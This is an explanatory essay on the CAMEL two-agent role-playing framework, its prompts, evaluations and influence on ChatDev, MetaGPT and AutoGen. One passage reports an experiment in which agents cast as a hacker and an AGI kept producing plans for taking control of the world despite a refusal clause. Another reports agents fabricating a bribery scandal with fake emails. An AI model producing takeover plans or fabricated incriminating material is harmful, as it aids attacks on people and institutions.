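# CAMEL and its influence on later multi-agent language-model frameworks

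## How CAMEL works and what its authors found

CAMEL is a method for getting two AI chat agents to finish a task by talking to each other, and an open-source software library built around that method. A group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia released it in March 2023. The name abbreviates the title of their paper, "Communicative Agents for 'Mind' Exploration of Large Language Model Society". Other groups soon published ChatDev, MetaGPT, AutoGen and other software in which several agents converse.

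A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. An agent is an LLM that has a role, instructions and a memory of the conversation, and acts over several steps. Developers set up an agent mainly through its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. A multi-agent framework is reusable software for setting up several agents and passing messages between them.

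Guohao Li, the paper's first author, came from a different area of AI. His university profile, KAUST's *Guohao Li*, lists computer vision and deep learning as his main interests. He took degrees at Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, then a doctorate at KAUST in 2023 under Bernard Ghanem, the paper's last author. CAMEL-AI's *We are Finding the Scaling Laws of Agents*, the team page of the open-source community Li later founded, also lists a postdoctoral post at Oxford, research at Intel and an early job at the start-up Kumo.AI. Li now runs CAMEL-AI and a company called Eigent.AI. Hasan Hammoud and Hani Itani contributed equally with him to the paper, and Dmitrii Khizbullin is the remaining author.

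In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues asked whether a second model could replace the person prompting a chat model. Chat models could already do complex work, but only while a person steered them turn by turn, and good steering takes knowledge of the subject. Someone who knows nothing about trading, for example, will struggle to write the prompts that lead a model to a working trading application. In *Building AI Society with Agents*, slides for the NeurIPS 2023 conference, Li traced the inspiration to Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, which explains intelligence as the joint product of many simple processes, each mindless on its own.

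### Two agents and a shared history

A person starts a session by providing an idea and picking two roles. In the paper's worked example, the idea is a trading bot for the stock market, and the roles are a stock trader and a Python programmer. The trader is the "AI user", an agent that stands in for the human and gives instructions. The programmer is the "AI assistant", an agent that answers with solutions. The human has nothing more to do once the session is running. Li and colleagues call this arrangement role-playing.

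Before the two begin, a third agent, the task specifier, turns the idea into a concrete task. Here the task was to build a bot that monitors social media for positive or negative comments about a stock and trades on the result. Agents usually need a definite task, which a non-expert may find hard to write. The step is optional, and *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023), a separate paper that summarises the procedure, lists it that way.

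The trader then instructs the programmer to install the necessary Python libraries, and the programmer replies with a list of them and the commands to install them. Next, the trader instructs the programmer to import the libraries, set up access to Twitter, write a function that scores the mood of a tweet, write another that fetches a share price, and so on.

In symbols, let $I_t$ be the instruction at step $t$, $S_t$ the solution, and $M_t$ the history of all instruction–solution pairs so far. With $U$ for the AI user and $A$ for the AI assistant, each round goes:

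$$I_{t+1} = U(M_t)$$

$$S_{t+1} = A(M_t,\, I_{t+1})$$

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(I_{t+1},\, S_{t+1})\}$$

Each new instruction depends on the conversation history, and each solution depends on that history plus the new instruction. The instruction and solution are then added to the history. Because both agents read the whole transcript at every turn, the total amount of text they process grows with the square of the conversation's length. The agents always speak in the same order, which makes CAMEL's conversation pattern static. In a dynamic pattern, which agents talk, and in what order, can change with the input.

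### The inception prompt

Humans write prompts only before the first message, and the agents then prompt each other until they stop. Li and colleagues call this technique inception prompting. It uses three prompts, one for the task specifier and a system prompt for each of the two agents. The two system prompts are nearly symmetrical, and each is phrased as if the agent's partner were speaking ("Never forget you are a [programmer] and I am a [trader]").

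Much of the wording is there because early conversations went wrong. Li and colleagues describe four failures.

| Failure | What happened | Wording that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Role flipping | The assistant started giving instructions and the user followed them | The assistant must never flip roles and never instruct |
| Repeated instruction | The assistant handed the instruction back unchanged | The assistant must write a specific solution that completes the request |
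| "Flake" reply | The assistant promised to do something and did not do it | Every reply must open with "Solution:" and give implementations and examples |
| Endless loop | The agents went on thanking each other or saying goodbye | The user must send an agreed end-of-task token, and nothing else, when the task is complete |

The prompt's clauses and the four failures match less closely than they appear to in a table. For example, no clause mentions repeated instructions, and the closest is the demand for a specific solution. The loops are the oddest of the four failures. In one published example, an agent remarked that the two seemed to be stuck in a loop, and then they went back to saying goodbye.

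Another clause keeps the conversation going by requiring the assistant to end each solution by asking for the next request. The user may give only one instruction at a time, in a fixed format with or without an accompanying input, because that format matches the data developers use to train models to follow instructions. The assistant must also decline anything it cannot do for physical, moral or legal reasons, but this clause was weak. When the team had the assistant play a hacker and the user play an artificial general intelligence, and gave them the idea of taking control of the world, the assistant kept supplying plans until the conversation reached its length limit.

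The team tested whether the prompt's wording mattered by removing most of its rules on communication and conduct and running the same tasks again. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, rated the solutions from the full prompt better in 75% of cases and those from the shortened prompt better in the other 25%.

### When a conversation stops

A session ends when the end-of-task token appears. The software also stops it if the user gives no instruction for three rounds, if the assistant gives an instruction (a sign of role flipping), if either agent reaches the model's limit on text length, or if the conversation reaches 40 messages. The 40-message cap is mainly meant to control cost.

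In the team's main set of conversations, the most common reason for stopping was role flipping, where the assistant began to give instructions, even though the prompt forbade this twice. Conversations about programming usually ended at the length limit, since code takes up space. Few conversations in either set reached 40 messages. The team tried removing the fixed format for the assistant's replies and, separately, adding a planner that split the task into steps beforehand. Each change made proper endings more common and role flipping rarer, but considerably increased flake replies.

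A session can also end properly with the job unfinished, because the AI user alone decides when the task is complete. In the trading-bot session, the stock trader sent the token after the programmer supplied a function to monitor social media continuously and trade on the results. But the programmer had defined `execute_trade` twice, first with three inputs and then with seven. Python keeps only the later definition, and the bot's main loop calls the function with three inputs, so the program would fail at that call. Neither agent ran any code in these sessions, so they had no way to discover the error.

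Users who want more control can add a critic, which can be another agent or a human. Each agent then offers several messages instead of one, and the critic chooses among them and explains the choice. CAMEL-AI's *Critic Agents and Tree Search*, part of the library's documentation, describes this as a tree search, which alternates between generating options (expansion) and picking one to pursue (selection). In the paper's demonstration, agents playing a postdoc and a PhD student draft a research proposal while a third agent, playing a professor, picks between their suggestions.

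### The conversations as data

Li and colleagues used role-playing to cheaply produce conversations for studying how agents behave. They had a model list 50 roles for the assistant and 50 for the user, then invent 10 tasks for every pairing. They named the resulting 25,000 conversations AI Society. Some of the pairings are strange, such as a physical therapist helping a filmmaker prepare actors for violent fight scenes. A second collection, Code, combines 20 programming languages, 50 fields of study and 50 tasks. The group also had GPT-4 write and solve individual problems in mathematics and science, without role-playing.

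They then used the data to train LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share it solved at the first attempt rose from 10.5% to 14.0%, and the share it solved within a hundred attempts rose from 36.5% to 57.9%. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind both of CAMEL's agents, scored 69.4% and 94.0%. In a separate test with GPT-4 as judge, the trained model beat the original on all 120 questions. The original was a weak baseline, because it had no training in answering questions and sometimes broke off before giving an answer.

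### Does the conversation beat a single answer?

The paper's main test compares CAMEL with a single reply from gpt-3.5-turbo to the same task. Li and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from AI Society and 100 from Code. For the AI Society tasks, they showed people both solutions side by side, without saying which was which, and collected 453 responses. GPT-4 judged the solutions for both sets of tasks. A further test compared CAMEL with gpt-3.5-turbo instructed to reason step by step before answering.

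| Tasks | Judge | Rival | CAMEL won | Rival won | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Society | People | Single answer | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| AI Society | GPT-4 | Single answer | 73.0% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Code | GPT-4 | Single answer | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-by-step comparison | GPT-4 | Step-by-step answer | 68.0% | 28.0% | 4.0% |

These margins are too wide to be luck. However, the results date from 2023 and used models that later ones have long since surpassed, so they do not show how a current model would perform with or without a partner. Even for 2023, the cause of the gap is debatable, because the design leaves open at least two explanations besides cooperation.

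Editing may have helped CAMEL in the evaluation. Before judging, GPT-4 condensed each CAMEL conversation into a finished solution, partly because its longer text limit suited the job and partly to hide the conversational format from the judges. The single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo was not edited this way. GPT-4, the stronger model, therefore wrote the final text for only one side, and it was also the judge in three of the four comparisons. Length may have helped too, and the team concedes that people may prefer longer answers whether or not they are better. In one sample task, a tool to suggest cuts for film footage, CAMEL's solution contains several Python scripts that extract frames, rebuild a video and track faces, but none that suggests cuts. The gpt-3.5-turbo solution lists six general steps and has no code.

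The other explanation is that CAMEL used more computation. It could use up to 40 messages on a task, plus the task specifier and the final edit, while the single model gave one reply. A fairer comparison would give a single agent the same amount of computation. Tran and Kiela (2026) ran a test of that kind in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave one agent and five multi-agent designs equal budgets of "thinking tokens", the text a model generates while reasoning, on questions that require several linked facts. At every budget except the smallest, the single agent scored best or was statistically tied with the best. Their questions have short, checkable answers, unlike CAMEL's open-ended tasks, so the result doesn't overturn the 2023 figures, but it does show how much an unequal budget can make a group of agents look better than it is.

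The second agent may not have mattered in itself. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove that when all agents run on the same model, one model can reproduce their exchange by switching between their system prompts while keeping a single history. The proof assumes that the choice of the next speaker depends only on the visible history, and that any randomness in the model's output is the same in both cases. CAMEL's experiments closely fit this description, since they used two copies of gpt-3.5-turbo that spoke in a fixed order and shared a transcript. Xu and colleagues did not test CAMEL itself, but they found across seven benchmarks that a single agent could match workflows of this type at lower cost.

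Splitting work between agents can still help. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, describe a trade-off in which a language model makes more errors as its context fills up, so a fresh agent with a short summary has an advantage, but the summary loses information. On a ledger reconciliation task, they predicted a break-even point of 10 steps, and the divided system did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, as predicted. Both of CAMEL's agents carry the full history, so no information is lost between them, but neither gets the benefit of a fresh context. Any advantage over one agent with an equal budget would have to come from something else, perhaps from writing down one instruction at a time.

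## What the release dates of 2023 show

CAMEL's developers say they were first, but the wording of the claim varies. In a post about its mission, CAMEL-AI (2024) wrote that since March 2023 it had been building "(to our knowledge) the first multi-agent framework based on ChatGPT". The front page of CAMEL's code repository has a bolder, unhedged version, "the first LLM (Large Language Model) multi-agent framework". That phrase appears in a code sample, in the printed answer of an agent that was given a web search tool and asked what CAMEL-AI is. The developers chose to publish the answer, but they did not make the claim in their own voice.

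At NeurIPS in December 2023, Li showed a slide listing six "communicative agents", with CAMEL at the top and Generative Agents and ChatDev among the others. The slide also has the words "The first" beside a link to a popular article about autonomous agents, so he may have made the claim there too.

The words "based on ChatGPT" greatly narrow the claim. OpenAI opened the model behind ChatGPT to outside developers on 1 March 2023, and CAMEL's library came out 20 days later. Any earlier framework based on ChatGPT would have had to appear within those 20 days.

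### The order of release

In an older version of the project's front page, Li and colleagues date the library's initial release to 21 March 2023 and the AI Society and Code datasets to 2 April. The paper came out on 31 March. Some later accounts merge these events. For example, *Camel-AI*, a short profile of the project by the company noze, dates the paper to 21 March. The ten-day difference matters here because several of CAMEL's closest rivals appeared in that period.

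Each of the three later frameworks has a paper with a public version history. *Communicative Agents for Software Development* (Qian, Cong et al., 2023) introduced ChatDev. *MetaGPT* (2023) followed about two weeks later, and *AutoGen* (Wu et al., 2023) came after that. The table lists the first version of each paper.

| Date in 2023 | What came out | Days after CAMEL's library |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | CAMEL library | 0 |
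| 31 March | CAMEL paper | 10 |
| 7 April | Generative Agents paper | 17 |
| 16 July | ChatDev paper | 117 |
| 1 August | MetaGPT paper | 133 |
| 16 August | AutoGen paper | 148 |

First versions matter here because researchers revise their papers. The MetaGPT paper went through seven versions, the last in November 2024, and the ChatDev paper went through five, the last in June 2024. A citation of CAMEL in a 2024 version may have been added later, so it is weak evidence of what the team had read when it designed the system.

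Papers and code also come out at different times. CAMEL's code preceded its paper, while the ChatDev team announced that its system was publicly available on 28 August, six weeks after its paper. AutoGen's developers began work on it inside FLAML, an older Microsoft library, then gave it its own repository. So AutoGen's design was certainly public by 16 August, and parts of it were public earlier.

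### Rivals for first place

Whether CAMEL was first depends on what counts as a multi-agent framework. If the term covers any program that combines several calls to a language model, CAMEL was not first. Researchers were already chaining prompts in 2022, feeding the output of one call into the next. Li and colleagues cite LangChain, a 2022 library that developers used for this.

Simulated groups of people also came earlier. *Social Simulacra* (2022) describes a tool for designers of online communities. A designer writes down a community's purpose, rules and some sample members, and a language model generates thousands more members, with their posts, replies and bad behaviour. Participants often could not tell the results from real community behaviour. But the simulated members had no memory of their own and no shared task, so they are not agents in the sense used here.

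Three other systems came out within days of CAMEL's paper. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT as a controller for other AI models. ChatGPT splits a user's request into subtasks, picks a model for each from the descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and then summarises the models' results. ChatGPT does all the planning, and the models it calls do not discuss anything with it.

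BabyAGI and Auto-GPT became far better known to the public that spring. Yohei Nakajima, who wrote BabyAGI, described its design in late March and released the code in early April. It runs in a loop in which one prompt carries out a task, another adds tasks based on the result, and a third reorders the list. Auto-GPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released at the end of March, gives a model a goal and lets it plan, search the web and run commands. It could also start helper agents for simple jobs, so it could loosely be called a multi-agent system. But its main loop is one model working towards a goal, and BabyAGI passes a task list between prompts, with no conversation between agents. CAMEL's developers borrowed from BabyAGI for their library's task-creation and task-prioritisation agents, which the CAMEL repository credits to Nakajima.

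*DERA* (2023), which also uses a dialogue between agents with assigned roles, was released very close to CAMEL. Both of its agents run on GPT-4. A "Researcher" works through the information and points out what is important, and a "Decider" judges what to do with those points and writes the final output. In tests on three medical tasks, DERA clearly improved on GPT-4 alone at summarising medical conversations and writing care plans, but it made little difference on exam questions, where GPT-4 alone scored 70%.

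DERA's paper went online on 30 March, one day before CAMEL's, but CAMEL was first by nine days if judged by the date of public code. Dating CAMEL's paper to 21 March would wrongly place it before DERA's. The margin is too small to credit either team with being first, and neither had time to copy the other.

CAMEL's claim to be first is strongest under the narrowest definition, a reusable library for setting up agents that talk to each other. DERA presented a way to improve a model's answers, chiefly in medicine. Li and colleagues presented a library with several kinds of agent and sample prompts, and they invited others to build on it. None of the rivals above offered that before 21 March. The claim still needs the hedge "to our knowledge", since a small project could easily have gone unnoticed among that month's many releases. The hedged claim is probably true, but the unhedged version depends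 on a definition that it does not give.

### Older roots

People had been connecting software agents for decades before chat models existed. Li and colleagues cite two of Marvin Minsky's books, including *The Society of Mind*, and in his slides Li credits Minsky with anticipating much of what language-model agents would need, including memory, chains of reasoning and communication. CAMEL draws on Minsky more for inspiration than for design, since each of its two agents is a complete language model that could attempt the whole task alone, unlike Minsky's simple processes.

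A closer technical ancestor is the agent communication language, a formal language that programs use to send each other requests and information. The CAMEL paper cites one from the early 1990s, KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language). *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, by Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, defines a message format and a protocol for handling messages. The work was part of a US defence research programme on building large knowledge bases that different systems could share and reuse.

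KQML's central idea is the "performative". *KAoS*, a description of another agent architecture from the 1990s, explains that the term comes by analogy from human sentences that perform an act, such as a promise. Each KQML message has a label for the act it performs, such as asking or telling. A program requesting a share price might send a message labelled `ask-one`, with separate fields for the recipient, the question, and the question's formal language and vocabulary. The recipient can answer only if its programmers prepared it for that language and vocabulary.

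CAMEL's fixed message labels and end-of-task token amount to a small protocol of the same kind. But everything after the label is ordinary English, which a chat model can interpret without a shared formal vocabulary, so a stock trader and a programmer can discuss share prices without anyone first defining the term. Conventional software can reject a message of the wrong type before it reaches the recipient. CAMEL's protocol is only an instruction in the prompt, which could not reliably prevent role flipping.

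Between KQML and CAMEL, researchers also tried letting agents work out their own signals. Li and colleagues cite several such projects from 2016 to 2018, in which agents learned to communicate through trial and error. These signals suit the task the agents trained on, but people can't easily read them or reuse them elsewhere.

Assigning roles and passing messages were both old ideas by 2023. Using plain language and general-purpose chat models for both was new, and it made them easy to do. Someone could change an agent's role from programmer to lawyer by editing one word of a prompt.

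### Generative Agents

The best-known multi-agent paper from around the time of CAMEL is Generative Agents, which a team from Stanford and Google released on 7 April 2023. The team simulated two days in the lives of 25 agents in Smallville, a small town modelled on the video game *The Sims*. The agents cook breakfast, go to work and chat when they meet, but the team gives them no joint task.

Each agent keeps a record of its experiences in plain language. The record soon grows too long to reread, so the software retrieves the entries that are most recent, important and relevant to the situation. The agent also periodically draws broader conclusions from its memories, which the team calls reflection. It plans its day and changes the plan as things happen. When the researchers removed memory, reflection or planning, the agents' behaviour became less believable.

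In the most famous episode, the researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party. She and others spread the word without further help, and five of the twelve agents she invited turned up. Of the seven who didn't, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go.

CAMEL probably did not influence Generative Agents, although it came out first and both have language models talking to each other in assigned characters. CAMEL's library had been public for 17 days, and its paper for seven, when the Generative Agents paper appeared. But the Generative Agents team estimated that building its architecture took roughly a year, which puts the start in about spring 2022. The simulation alone took several days to run and cost thousands of dollars. By 3 April, three days after CAMEL's paper appeared, the team was already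 checking web references for its own paper.

Generative Agents also has a more obvious source in *Social Simulacra*, which its lead researcher, Joon Sung Park, had led the year before. The later project gives simulated people the memory that the earlier ones lacked. The Generative Agents paper does not cite CAMEL. CAMEL's conference version does not cite Generative Agents either, although it came out months later and Li discussed the project in his slides. Missing citations therefore prove little by themselves, but together with the year of development they make independent work the much more likely explanation.

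### Who could have influenced whom

ChatDev, MetaGPT and AutoGen appeared too late to have shaped CAMEL's original design, unless there was private contact or early code that nobody has pointed to. There was enough time for CAMEL to influence them, since ChatDev's paper came 107 days after CAMEL's and AutoGen's came 138 days after. The three later papers appeared at intervals of only about two weeks, so similarities among them may well have arisen separately or from a common source.

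A team designing a framework in the summer of 2023 could have taken the idea of conversing agents from CAMEL, Generative Agents, or several other projects. Li's slides include three from May. In one, models play a buyer and a seller haggling over a price. In a second, they play repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in the third, they debate to correct each other's mistakes. Another project in the slides, from July, has robots plan their movements together through conversation.

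The developers of a later framework could also have come up with the idea on their own. CAMEL's developers released their ChatGPT-based library within three weeks of getting access to the model, and DERA's developers arrived at a similar design at almost the same time. If two groups could do that independently in March, others could do it by July. The release dates make it possible that CAMEL influenced the later frameworks, but showing that it did would take other evidence, such as an acknowledgement, a borrowed prompt or shared code.

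## What later frameworks took from CAMEL, by their own account

Some of CAMEL's developers also worked on *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, released in May 2023, two months after CAMEL. The paper describes experiments with groups of up to 129 AI models on seven kinds of task. It uses CAMEL for the broadest kind, in which a user may ask for anything that words can describe.

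In one session, agents playing a Python programmer and a game developer designed dice games. In another, an agent playing a gossip columnist and its partner invented a bribery scandal about a politician called John, including incriminating emails and a quotation from a political analyst. Every reply in that transcript ends with "Next request", as CAMEL's inception prompt requires, so the team probably left the prompts largely unchanged.

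Li, Hammoud and Ghanem co-wrote *Mindstorms*, and many of their co-authors also worked at KAUST. Li and Hammoud ran the CAMEL experiment themselves, so it is weak evidence of CAMEL's appeal to outsiders. *Mindstorms* gives examples for this task but no scores, and its groups of agents for the other tasks are designed differently. To improve a prompt for an image generator, for instance, 26 small teams of agents each rewrote it in a different artistic style, and 50 critics voted on the results.

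### ChatDev

Of the three later frameworks, ChatDev most clearly builds on CAMEL. In the first version of the ChatDev paper, from July 2023, Qian and colleagues thank two earlier projects, CAMEL and AgentVerse (software for simulating scenarios with several agents), for the "initial foundation" on which they built ChatDev.

ChatDev simulates a software company. A user asks for a program, such as the board game Gomoku, and the agents work through four phases: designing, coding, testing and documenting. Each phase consists of conversations between two agents, an instructor and an assistant. The chief executive and the chief product officer might first agree that the game should be a desktop application. The chief executive then settles on Python with the chief technology officer, who instructs a programmer to write the code. A reviewer asks for changes, and a tester runs the code and reports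 errors. The last conversations produce installation instructions and a user manual. Qian and colleagues call this sequence a chat chain.

Each of these conversations works much like a CAMEL session. The developers use inception prompting and cite CAMEL for it. Their prompts guard against repeated instructions, uninformative replies and infinite loops, which closely match three of the four failures that Li and colleagues described. The rule for updating the conversation is also nearly the same. Let $I_t$ be the instructor's message, $A_t$ the assistant's message, $M_t$ the history and $D_t$ the decisions reached so far. Then:

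$$I_{t+1} = \text{Instructor}(M_t,\, D_t)$$

$$A_{t+1} = \text{Assistant}(M_t,\, I_{t+1},\, D_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(I_{t+1},\, A_{t+1})\}$$

$$D_{t+1} = D_t \cup \psi(I_{t+1},\, A_{t+1})$$

The step $\psi$ extracts any decision from the latest exchange. (The July paper swaps the symbols for the two agents in the first two lines, evidently by mistake.) Without $D$, these are CAMEL's equations with the agents renamed. Qian and colleagues credit the history to Generative Agents and use its term "memory stream". But ChatDev's agents receive the full record of their conversation, apart from outdated code, as CAMEL's agents do, while those in Generative Agents retrieve only selected memories.

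ChatDev also contains CAMEL's code. Hugging Face's *Duplicate from sp12138sp/ChatDev*, a copy of the software, has a folder named `camel` with files for chat agents, critics and role-playing. The header of CAMEL-AI's *ChatDev / camel /agents /role_playing.py* (2023) assigns the copyright to CAMEL-AI.org and puts the file under the Apache licence, which lets others reuse code if they keep such notices. In another copy of that file, also under the copyright of CAMEL-AI (2023), the `RolePlaying` class uses both CAMEL's agents and ChatDev's own utilities, so someone adapted CAMEL's code to work inside ChatDev. Users posted these copies, which are not the official repository, but ChatDev's developers are by far the most likely to have adapted the code, given their acknowledgement.

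Qian and colleagues also changed CAMEL's approach substantially. ChatDev uses a controlled version of role flipping, which CAMEL treated as a failure. A programmer agent told to implement every unimplemented method may fill in methods that are supposed to stay empty. To prevent this, the two agents swap roles, and one asks which methods are still missing. They then swap back, and the instructor uses the answer to give a more specific instruction. The team calls this thought instruction and also uses it in testing, because the programmer did not always follow the error messages from running the code.

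ChatDev also lets either agent end a conversation by sending an end marker followed by the decision, such as the choice of Python, whereas in CAMEL only the AI user may declare the task complete. If the agents agree but omit the marker, the software starts a fresh chat and asks the assistant to summarise what they decided. This reduces some of the harm from endless loops but doesn't prevent them, and Qian and colleagues still saw agents repeatedly thanking each other after reaching agreement.

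The team also tested ChatDev on 70 tasks picked at random from CAMEL's programming collection. On average, a program took just under seven minutes to produce, cost about 30 US cents, and had about 132 lines of code. The team reports that 86.66% of the programs ran without failing. No whole number out of 70 gives that percentage, so the team may have run only some of them. A program can also run without doing what the user wanted. The July paper does not compare ChatDev with CAMEL or with a single model, so it doesn't show how much the phases and role swaps helped.

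The LangChain library also had a version of CAMEL by August 2023. Wu and colleagues mention it in the AutoGen paper while arguing that LangChain's own agents were not designed to work together. The programmers of the LangChain version wrote its agents from scratch instead of using LangChain's, and took only basic parts from the library, such as its connections to AI models. This version reused CAMEL's method, but the AutoGen paper does not report how many people used it.

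### MetaGPT

*MetaGPT* cites CAMEL mainly as an example of what to improve on. An early version of the paper calls CAMEL "a simple role-play agent framework" that can write programs from a one-sentence request. It criticizes both CAMEL and ChatDev for having agents communicate through ordinary conversation instead of standard engineering documents, and for not making full use of what human teams have learned about managing work. It also lists unproductive loops among the problems that remain when agents cooperate.

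MetaGPT uses a standardized operating procedure (SOP), a fixed workflow that specifies who produces which document and when. If a user asks for the number puzzle 2048, a product manager agent writes a requirements document with prioritised goals and an analysis of competing products. An architect turns it into a technical design, and a project manager works out how to meet each requirement. An engineer then writes the code, and a quality assurance engineer tests it. Each role has a name, a job title, a goal and constraints, such as following a particular coding standard.

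The documents are meant to stop errors from spreading. When agents talk freely, one agent's false statement becomes part of the next agent's input, and MetaGPT argues that the errors grow as the exchange continues. A document with required sections gives the next agent something definite to check and a human something to read.

MetaGPT's agents also share information differently from CAMEL's, which reread the whole transcript at every turn. MetaGPT's agents publish their work to a shared message pool, and each agent subscribes to or searches for the information it needs. An engineer can take the architect's design from the pool without talking to the architect.

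This reads like a reaction against CAMEL, but it is hard to tell how large a part CAMEL played. The early version names four works the team built on: ReAct, Reflexion, Toolformer and SwiftSage. These are mostly about how an agent reasons, learns from its mistakes or uses tools, and CAMEL is not among them. The workflow comes from human software teams, which used such procedures long before chat models existed. The early version also has no KAUST author. Two KAUST researchers joined the author list after the design was public, so the university connection is weak evidence that CAMEL shaped the design.

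MetaGPT's early experiments did not test the criticism of CAMEL. The team compared MetaGPT with AutoGPT, AgentVerse and LangChain, and used lines of generated code to measure how complex a program each system could handle. That measure favours long programs even when shorter ones would do.

A fixed workflow can also produce irrelevant output when the task does not suit it. Wu and colleagues gave MetaGPT a mathematics problem, to simplify an expression with square roots. It responded with product goals, user stories and an analysis of imaginary competitors called Product A to Product F, and the tester stopped the run. CAMEL's free conversation at least does not treat every request as one for a software product.

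### AutoGen

AutoGen's developers discuss CAMEL as a rival rather than a source. Their framework treats almost everything as a conversation. An agent can be a language model, a person, a tool such as a program that runs code, or a combination of these. All agents send and receive messages the same way and reply automatically, so a conversation continues by itself once it starts.

Developers can use these parts to build dynamic conversations as well as static ones. In a group chat, a manager agent uses a language model to choose the next speaker. In a tutoring example, a student's assistant contacts an expert when it cannot solve a problem satisfactorily. Wu and colleagues also rebuilt OptiGuide, a Microsoft system that answers questions about supply chains, and cut its core workflow code from over 430 lines to 100.

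The first version of the AutoGen paper, from August 2023, includes a table comparing AutoGen with CAMEL, MetaGPT, BabyAGI and research on debates between models. Of these four, the table marks only CAMEL as general infrastructure for building applications. It also lists CAMEL's conversations as static, with no ability to run code and no human participation.

The table's entry on human involvement is doubtful. CAMEL's optional critic can be a person who chooses between the agents' proposed messages, which is a form of involvement, although AutoGen gives people more freedom by letting them write their own messages or skip a turn. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.societies.role_playing* imports a `Human` class, but its copyright notice covers 2023 and 2024, so the code does not establish whether the class existed when Wu and colleagues made the table.

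The August version of the AutoGen paper had the comparison in its main text. By October 2023 it had been moved to an appendix, and the main text called other work on multiple agents "contemporaneous". That word fits MetaGPT, whose paper came out about two weeks before AutoGen's, but is less accurate for CAMEL, whose paper had been public for four and a half months. Both versions cite CAMEL and describe its method. The August introduction cites the research on debates, but not CAMEL, when explaining why several agents might work better than one.

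The October version adds a much stronger criticism. Wu and colleagues write that CAMEL "cannot effectively solve problems in most cases", mainly because it cannot run tools or code. They do not give a success rate for CAMEL. What they show is one preliminary test, using the same square-root problem they gave MetaGPT:

$$\frac{\sqrt{160}}{\sqrt{252}} \times \frac{\sqrt{245}}{\sqrt{108}}$$

AutoGen solved a math problem, whose answer is $5\sqrt{42}/27$, in all three attempts. Wu and colleagues also tried CAMEL, with a "Math Solver" as the AI user and a "Python Programmer" as the AI assistant. They report that the resulting code could not run and that the agents kept talking without giving an answer.

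The transcript suggests that the trouble began before anyone needed to run code, when CAMEL's task specifier rewrote the problem as a request for a program that would accept four integers and simplify the result. The agents then started building that program in small steps, first importing libraries and then defining an empty function. Their code also converted each square root to a decimal, which loses the exact form the question asks for. Running the code would have exposed some of these mistakes, but a user could have avoided the first by switching off the optional task specifier.

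Wu and colleagues also tested AutoGen on a standard set of 5,000 mathematics problems, where it solved 69.48% and GPT-4 alone solved 55.18%. They did not include CAMEL in that comparison. A single problem is not enough to support a claim about "most cases", but their general point about tools is plausible, and CAMEL's trading bot is a good example because running it once would have revealed its error.

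### Similar parts, different jobs

AutoGen's simplest setup looks a lot like CAMEL, though its agents divide the work differently. It has two agents, an assistant and a "user proxy" that stands in for a human, and their conversation ends with the stop word "TERMINATE".

| | CAMEL | AutoGen's default pair |
|---|---|---|
| What the user agent runs on | A language model | A person, a code runner or both |
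| Who plans the steps | The AI user | The assistant |
| Who runs code | Neither agent | The user proxy |
| Who signals the end | The AI user | The assistant |

In CAMEL, the AI user leads the work. In AutoGen, the assistant decides what to try, usually by writing code, and the user proxy runs the code and returns the output or error message. A person can interrupt with a correction, such as asking for a chart to show percentage changes instead.

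The shared names are weak evidence of borrowing too. "User" and "assistant" are OpenAI's labels for the two sides of a chat, so any developer working with its models already had them. Anyone writing software in which agents reply to each other automatically also needs a way to stop them, and a stop word is an obvious one. Wu and colleagues describe AutoGen as a spinoff from FLAML, which gives it a documented origin outside CAMEL. None of this rules out influence from CAMEL. The AutoGen team knew of CAMEL by August 2023, but does not say in its papers when it first read about it or whether it changed anything as a result.

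### The dispute over credit

According to the description of The TalkTank's podcast interview with Li, *Finding the scaling laws of agent*, CAMEL and AutoGen had an academic "conflict" because AutoGen's developers cited CAMEL's early work but did not give the CAMEL team enough credit. The podcast comes from LSE SU Entrepreneurs, a student group at the London School of Economics. The description does not quote Li or anyone from AutoGen, or explain what credit the CAMEL team thought it deserved.

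The complaint, as the podcast describes it, is that CAMEL received too little credit. The description includes no accusation that AutoGen's developers copied code or left CAMEL out, and the August paper does include CAMEL. It also doesn't mention the word "contemporaneous", the move to an appendix or the harsh verdict based on one test, all of which the CAMEL team could have objected to. It puts CAMEL "almost half a year ahead of Microsoft", which is roughly right, since CAMEL's library came out just under five months before AutoGen's paper. Being ahead would entitle CAMEL to a citation, which it received. Whether it was owed more depends on what AutoGen's developers took from it, which the podcast's account does not settle.

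## How others compare CAMEL, and how widely it is used

The two teams disputing credit both have a stake in the outcome, but outside researchers have also compared the frameworks. One of these comparisons seems to rely on a rival's account of CAMEL.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, about a year after CAMEL's release. They introduce three open-source frameworks in detail, MetaGPT, CAMEL and AutoGen, so they still treated CAMEL as a tool that people might use. They present MetaGPT as an assembly line that reduces false statements by following human workflows, and AutoGen as the most customisable, because developers can program its agents in both plain language and code. In their account, CAMEL helps agents cooperate without supervision and gives researchers conversations to study.

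In a passage on software development, Guo and colleagues' survey also gives CAMEL a founding role, stating that it "first proposes a simple role-play agent framework" for programming from a one-sentence instruction. Apart from the word "first", this closely follows the wording of the early MetaGPT paper. The survey's next remarks, that ChatDev lacks advanced human teamwork experience and that MetaGPT supplies it, also match that paper's argument. The passage is therefore weak independent evidence of what each framework contributed.

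The survey's main table sorts dozens of projects by application, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and Generative Agents. CAMEL and AutoGen are both missing, probably because neither is tied to one application.

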